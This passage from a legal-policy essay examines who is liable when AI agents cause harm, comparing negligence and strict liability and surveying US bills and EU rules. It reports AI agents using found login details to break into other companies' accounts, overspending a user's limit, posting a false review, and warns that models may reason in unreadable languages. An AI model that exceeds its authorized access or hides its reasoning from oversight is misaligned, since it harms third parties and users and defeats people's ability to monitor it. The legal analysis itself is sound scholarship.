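The provider is the better defendant in a negligence claim because it could have programmed the harness to refuse any password the user had not supplied. It would also struggle to argue that the event was unforeseeable, because OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July 2026 that its models had used publicly exposed login details to enter four accounts on other companies' services. Under AB 316, neither the provider nor the woman could argue that the AI agent had acted on its own, but she could still show that she had taken reasonable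 care. An operator who told an agent to use any login it could find would not have that defense.

The shop shares some of the blame if it left the password where anyone could find it. AB 316 lets the provider present evidence of that.

### An invented example with numbers

A hypothetical example makes the argument about control easier to test. Suppose an AI agent gets one shopping task in 1,000 wrong, and each error costs someone $500. The expected harm is $0.50 per task.

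In one version of the product, the user approves each step. Carefully checking the approval screens takes $0.05 worth of the user's time per task and catches 80 percent of the errors, which saves $0.40. In the other version, the AI agent runs alone. Reviewing all its work would cost $2 per task, but the provider can add a safeguard for $0.10 that halves the errors and saves $0.25. The table assumes that a user's check catches the same share of errors with or without the safeguard.

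| Precaution | Cost per task | Expected harm left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.00 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| User checks each step | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.15 |
| Provider adds safeguard | $0.10 | $0.25 | $0.35 |
| Both | $0.15 | $0.05 | $0.20 |
| User reviews unattended work | $2.00 | $0.00 at best | $2.00 or more |

American courts often treat people as careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent. Judge Learned Hand put this rule into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). When users approve each step, one who clicks "yes" without looking skips a $0.05 check that would save $0.40. The user should bear the loss if the screen showed the error. The provider was not careless to leave out its safeguard, since adding it to a proper user check would cost $0.10 and save only another $0.05. That changes if the screen hid the price or demanded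 so many approvals that checking them cost far more than $0.05.

When the AI agent runs alone, a user who doesn't review its work is not careless, because the review would cost $2 and prevent only $0.50 of harm. A provider that omitted the safeguard would be careless and should bear the loss.

The burden of proof could prevent this result. A plaintiff normally has to show that the missing precaution would *more likely than not* have prevented the loss. The user's check, at 80 percent, easily meets that standard, but a safeguard that stops exactly half of all errors does not, so a provider that left it out might win every case. To win, the plaintiff would need evidence that the safeguard would probably have stopped the particular error. For example, a spending cap might miss many kinds of mistake but stop every order above the limit.

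Some errors will happen even if everyone is careful. With the safeguard in place, $0.25 of expected harm remains on each unattended task. Under a negligence rule the victim bears it, while under strict liability the provider pays and can add $0.25 to its price. Strict liability seems fairer when the victim is a stranger, and it gives the provider a reason to look for better safeguards that no court has thought of. It also gives some weight to the argument about delegation and profit. In this example, running the agent unattended costs $0.20 more per task than careful approval. If users pay that through the price, they will choose the unattended version only when it is worth the extra money.

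### When a party cannot pay

These results assume that whoever is liable can pay for the loss. Suppose a careless user could pay only $50 of a $500 loss. The user's expected liability is then $0.05 per task, and checking would reduce it by only $0.04. Since the check costs $0.05, a self-interested user would skip it. In this example, users have a financial reason to check only if they could pay at least $62.50 for each error.

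If users are not really checking, the provider should carry more of the responsibility even though they approve each step, because its $0.10 safeguard again saves $0.25. The provider can also make a proper check harder to skip, for instance by having the user type in the total before a large payment.

A provider may also be unable to pay. Without the safeguard, a million unattended tasks would produce 1,000 errors costing $500,000. The safeguard would cost $100,000 and prevent $250,000 of harm. But if the provider has only $100,000 to lose, it will go bankrupt with or without the safeguard, so it has little financial reason to buy it. Raising the damages would not help. The victims would need a different defendant that could pay, such as a developer or deployer that had also been careless. For purely economic losses, California generally lets a victim collect the full amount from any one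 of several negligent defendants. That defendant must then recover the others' shares from them. A firm with money therefore has a reason to check whom it supplies or hires.

If no solvent party was careless, victims could recover money only from insurance or funds set aside in advance. An insurer could also require the safeguard before agreeing to cover the provider. Insurance and reserves matter more when rare disasters are counted as well as small errors. If one task in a million caused $1 million of damage, that would add $1 to the expected harm of every task, twice as much as all the $500 mistakes together. Very few users could pay for such a loss, and many small providers could not either.

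## What legislators propose

Gabriel Weil has warned that AI agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, and that "no one could be liable under current law". *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his warning and several attempts in Congress to change that law. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* quotes Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, on the shift "from AI that answers questions to AI that takes actions". Lieu's bill would let the Department of Homeland Security throttle a rogue system, which might stop an attack but would not compensate anyone.

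Congress has passed very little of what legislators have proposed. In August, the law firm Steptoe (2026), which tracks selected AI bills, listed one that had become law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which deals with intimate images published without consent. None of the proposals below appears to have become law since. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

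### Ending or narrowing Section 230

In June 2023 Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. It would have denied online services Section 230 immunity from civil claims and state criminal charges over conduct involving their use or provision of generative AI. Hawley tried to pass it by unanimous consent that December, but Senator Ted Cruz objected, and the bill lapsed in January 2025.

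The bill created no new liability, so a plaintiff would still have had to prove negligence, defamation or some other wrong. It defined generative AI by what a system can produce, so it would have applied whether or not anyone had ordered a particular act. But the word "use" was broad enough to threaten sites that only use AI to sort other people's posts, the kind of overreach that Miers and Inserra warned about.

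Later proposals would end Section 230 for everyone. Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham introduced a bill in December 2025 that would repeal it two years after the bill becomes law. Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would also repeal it, according to Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) adds that the draft would give developers and deployers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm.

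Repealing Section 230 alone would do little about AI agents, because the law already gives providers only a weak defense for words their models compose and a weaker one for purchases and logins their agents make. Review sites and people who repost other people's words would lose much more protection.

### The Hawley–Murphy bill on hacking

At the end of September 2026, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which responds to intrusions like those of July. It would amend the CFAA to make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking in some cases. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), developers would be liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of it. Operators would be liable if they knew that their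 agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.

Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes the test for users more simply, as reckless deployment. The wording matters because people can be reckless by ignoring a serious risk, even if they don't know that harm will follow. Graham (2026) reported on October 1 in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the senators had introduced the bill, but a day later LaCasse wrote in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that they planned to introduce it.

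The developer's test fits the Hugging Face break-in well. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it knew that they could, and a court would mainly have to decide whether its precautions were reasonable. If the bill counts the company that writes the harness as a developer, the provider in the refund case would face the same question about letting its AI agent use a password the agent had found online. The woman would probably not be liable under either version of the operator's test. The bill would not affect the $2,600 order or the false review, since neither involved hacking.

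Its main weakness is that developers could face criminal penalties for something close to ordinary carelessness. Murphy says executives could go to prison. American criminal law usually requires some awareness of wrongdoing, and a company that merely "should have known" may have had none. Congress could keep the "should have known" test for civil suits and require recklessness for prosecutions.

### The hearing on September 30

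At a hearing of the Senate subcommittee he chairs, Hawley argued that AI agents are products, and that people who make them recklessly should be responsible if one crashes a hospital emergency room or shuts down a bank. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that Hawley wants product-liability standards for developers.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the senators that plaintiffs and regulators could already bring civil cases. He pointed to state tort law, which judges can adapt to new situations, and to the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices. He thought criminal law would work less well because legislators had written its intent requirements for humans. According to LaCasse, he suggested letting consumers sue developers and deployers under the CFAA when an AI agent carries out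 a cyberattack. He also recommended strict liability for serious physical injury or death connected to such an attack. Strict liability would therefore not cover the Hugging Face break-in or any of the three events in the refund case.

Kurt Gaudette, of the industrial security company Dragos, described an AI model that had guided an attacker toward a water facility's control network, in an operation that included more than 2,800 attempts on login credentials. Unlike the July intrusions, a person directed that attack, and the CFAA already applies to that person. The attack is evidence of danger, but it doesn't show a gap in the law on acts that no person ordered.

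Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, warned that within 12 months models might develop languages that people cannot understand. He wanted Congress to require readable records of the models' reasoning. Such records would also matter in court, because much of the evidence about what OpenAI's agents were trying to do comes from their written reasoning, which would be of little use to a plaintiff if nobody could read it.

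Several Republicans on the subcommittee were more worried about falling behind China. Roll Call reports that Democrats focused on mandatory safety standards and reviews, and that Senator Andy Kim doubted voluntary commitments would be enough. No AI developer testified, so the senators heard little about what wider liability might cost the companies or their customers. Hawley had invited Sam Altman, who declined, and OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only the Friday before.

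### AI systems as products

The broadest liability bill is older than the July intrusions. Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, and the Senate does not appear to have voted on it. The text of the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* treats every AI system as a product and makes a developer liable for harm caused by any of the following:

- careless design
- careless instructions or warnings
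- a broken promise about the product
- a defective and unreasonably dangerous product, even if the developer took all possible care

Under the bill, a plaintiff who alleges careless design would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, unless the product's design was "manifestly unreasonable". However, courts could sometimes infer a defect from the kind of accident that occurred, without proof of exactly what went wrong. The bill does not expressly require a plaintiff who relies on the last ground to propose a safer design, but that plaintiff would still have to prove that the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous when used or misused in a foreseeable way.

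The bill would remove several obstacles that plaintiffs face under state law. Its definition of "harm" includes financial and reputational injury, so the economic-loss rule would not defeat a claim over the $2,600 order. Its definition of "design" includes "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product", so a developer could not avoid liability by showing that nobody had designed its AI agent to hack. Plaintiffs claiming careless design would still have to prove that the risk was foreseeable, but that is easier now that companies have disclosed similar incidents. Developers and deployers also could not enforce terms that waive users' rights or unreasonably limit liability.

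Other provisions fit AI agents badly. A "deployer" is anyone who uses an AI system, even for personal purposes, so the term covers the woman in the refund case. She would normally be liable only for substantially modifying the product or intentionally misusing it. But if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, a court could hold her liable to the same extent as the developer. She could then seek reimbursement from the developer, but she would get nothing if it was bankrupt. Congress should limit this rule to businesses, which can check a supplier's finances and buy insurance.

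A business might not be able to sue under the bill. The bill refers to harm to businesses, and its definition of "claimant" includes companies. But the section that creates the right to sue lists only the federal and state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. If courts read "individual" to mean a human being, a company such as Hugging Face would have to rely on other laws.

Barnes & Thornburg reads the bill as closing off Section 230 arguments because the bill treats AI systems as products. The bill may help plaintiffs less than that reading suggests, because it does not amend Section 230. A defendant could still argue that a particular claim treats it as the publisher of someone else's information.

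The bill would also cover harm that occurred before its enactment if the suit is filed afterward, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. Victims of the July intrusions might benefit, but new liability for past conduct cannot make that conduct safer. Reason (2025) suggested that *Garcia* and *Raine v. OpenAI*, another suit over a teenager's suicide, could soon clarify whether AI companies owe a duty of care. *Garcia* has since settled without an appeals court ruling, which makes waiting for the courts less attractive.

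Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has also proposed strict liability in the CLAIM Act, which she released as a draft on October 7, 2026, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Stanciuc writes that the bill would make developers liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. According to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026), it would make it easier for third parties to sue. If the final bill keeps strict liability, a victim would not need to show that anyone ordered the AI agent's act or could reasonably have prevented it.

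The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, proposes strict liability only for catastrophic harm from the most powerful systems. It argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory. Its separate model bill would hold the developer liable as the manufacturer unless someone else had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. The bill would also bar the defense that a model had "acted on its own".

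### Europe's product rules

The European Union has already classified software as a product in its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. Manufacturers, including developers of AI systems, are strictly liable for defective products. Courts must consider a product's ability to learn after its release. According to the directive's explanatory preamble, a company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm that behavior causes.

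Even so, the directive would not help anyone in the refund case. Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, damage to private property, or the loss or corruption of data they do not use for work. A user might have a claim if her AI agent erased her family photographs, but not if it overspent. The recitals also exclude information, such as the content of an e-book, much as the Ninth Circuit did with the mushroom guide.

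The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. Under some conditions, courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what an AI system did. They could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement. The product directive gives claimants similar help with evidence, but only for the losses it covers. European victims of an unwanted purchase or a false review must rely mainly on national law, as the publishers did when they sued Google in Munich.

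### Duties to the user

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI AGENT Act on July 21, 2026, the day OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Warner focuses on the relationship between a consumer and an AI agent. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI agents "must be accountable to the people they serve". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that the bill was then pending in the Senate Commerce Committee.

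A summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) describes a duty of loyalty to the user. Davis Wright Tremaine lists more specific duties, which would require providers to follow the user's instructions and expectations, avoid self-dealing and foreseeable harm, keep auditable records, and use the care of an ordinarily prudent person. Users could not waive these duties. Providers would also have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, which could penalize them or cancel their registration.

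Congress would therefore impose many of a legal agent's duties on the company that provides an AI agent, without having to decide whether software can consent or own property. If the AI agent exceeded a $500 limit, the company would probably have broken those duties. But the bill does not specify who bears the resulting loss, or when an AI agent can bind its user to a contract. The law firm gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than expected. The bill would leave that dispute, like the woman's dispute with the second seller, to existing law.

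The bill would also require large platforms to admit registered AI agents on the same terms as users, and to report any refusal to the Federal Trade Commission. Amazon, which tried to ban Perplexity's shopping agent, could not simply ban all outside shopping agents. However, the bill is written for agents that enter through a separate interface, and does not address those that work through the user's own browser, as Perplexity's Comet does.

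Third parties also need to know whom to sue. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler have proposed federal technical standards for identifying the people behind AI agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). Such standards might have helped Scott Shambaugh find MJ Rathbun's operator, but they would be voluntary for most organizations, and an operator who wanted to hide could ignore them.

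### Limiting liability

The White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, published on March 20, 2026, recommended that states not hold developers liable for "third parties' unlawful use of their models". The Institute for Security and Technology argues that, if Congress adopted this recommendation, the federal rule could protect developers without anyone deciding whether Section 230 covers AI.

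As worded, the recommendation protects a developer when a criminal uses its model, as in the attack on the water facility. It does not clearly cover an act that nobody ordered. The woman in the refund case made a lawful request, and OpenAI itself was running the models that broke into Hugging Face. A developer would still try to describe many accidents as somebody's misuse. The Institute for Security and Technology expects the hardest disputes to involve state laws that require continuous monitoring, because a developer can argue that such a law in effect punishes it for what users do.

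By the fall, officials were speaking more favorably about lawsuits. According to Stanciuc, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, also prefers existing liability law to new rules. Their position fits the framework if developers are responsible for their own designs and criminals for misuse. But lawsuits can replace regulation only if victims have a claim they can win, and Weil and Ohm both identify gaps in the law.

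The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, would give AI developers immunity from some claims over errors when licensed professionals use their products to serve clients. PYMNTS reports that developers would first have to publish a description of the model and its key design specifications. The immunity depends on a doctor or lawyer being able to judge the software's work. This makes sense when a lawyer reads a draft before filing it, but much less sense when an AI agent sends a client's documents to the wrong person before the lawyer can review the action.

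### What would happen to state tort law

Congress can displace state law, including judge-made tort rules, and small differences in a statute's wording can decide how much state law survives. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court allowed a tort suit over a boat propeller because the federal statute displaced only a state "law or regulation". In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court blocked a suit over a medical catheter because the statute displaced state "requirements", which the Court read to include tort duties.

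| Proposal | Effect on state law |
|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Displaces only conflicting law; states may protect people more |
| Trump America AI Act (draft) | Displaces some AI rules; states may protect people more |
| RISE Act | Displaces covered claims against developers, except for fraud, knowing misrepresentation and non-professional use |
| White House framework | Displaces rules on AI development and liability for third parties' unlawful use; keeps general fraud, consumer and child-protection laws |
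| Great American AI Act (draft) | Displaces laws on AI development for three years |
| Senate draft of September 2026 | Displaces state AI laws |

The Hawley–Murphy bill would add to the CFAA, which has long operated alongside state computer-crime and tort law. The last two drafts in the table are riskier for plaintiffs. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Senate negotiators would combine their override of state AI laws with a federal duty of care. The fairness of that exchange depends on whether injured people could sue over a breach of the duty or only a federal agency could enforce it.

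Trahan wrote the Great American AI Act with Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Roll Call (2026) reports that its three-year limit on state laws had already drawn strong opposition, and according to DLA Piper (2026), the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release. Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) emphasizes public safety plans, incident reports and outside audits for the largest developers, none of which would compensate victims for their losses.

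A law "related to AI development" most obviously means a statute written for AI companies. California's AB 316, which stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, would be more exposed to federal preemption than ordinary negligence law. But a jury that finds a provider careless for leaving out a spending check is in effect telling companies how to build AI agents, and a provider could cite *Riegel* if Congress chose the word "requirements". The simplest way to protect people like the woman and the shop would be a clause stating that general tort, contract and consumer law still applies.
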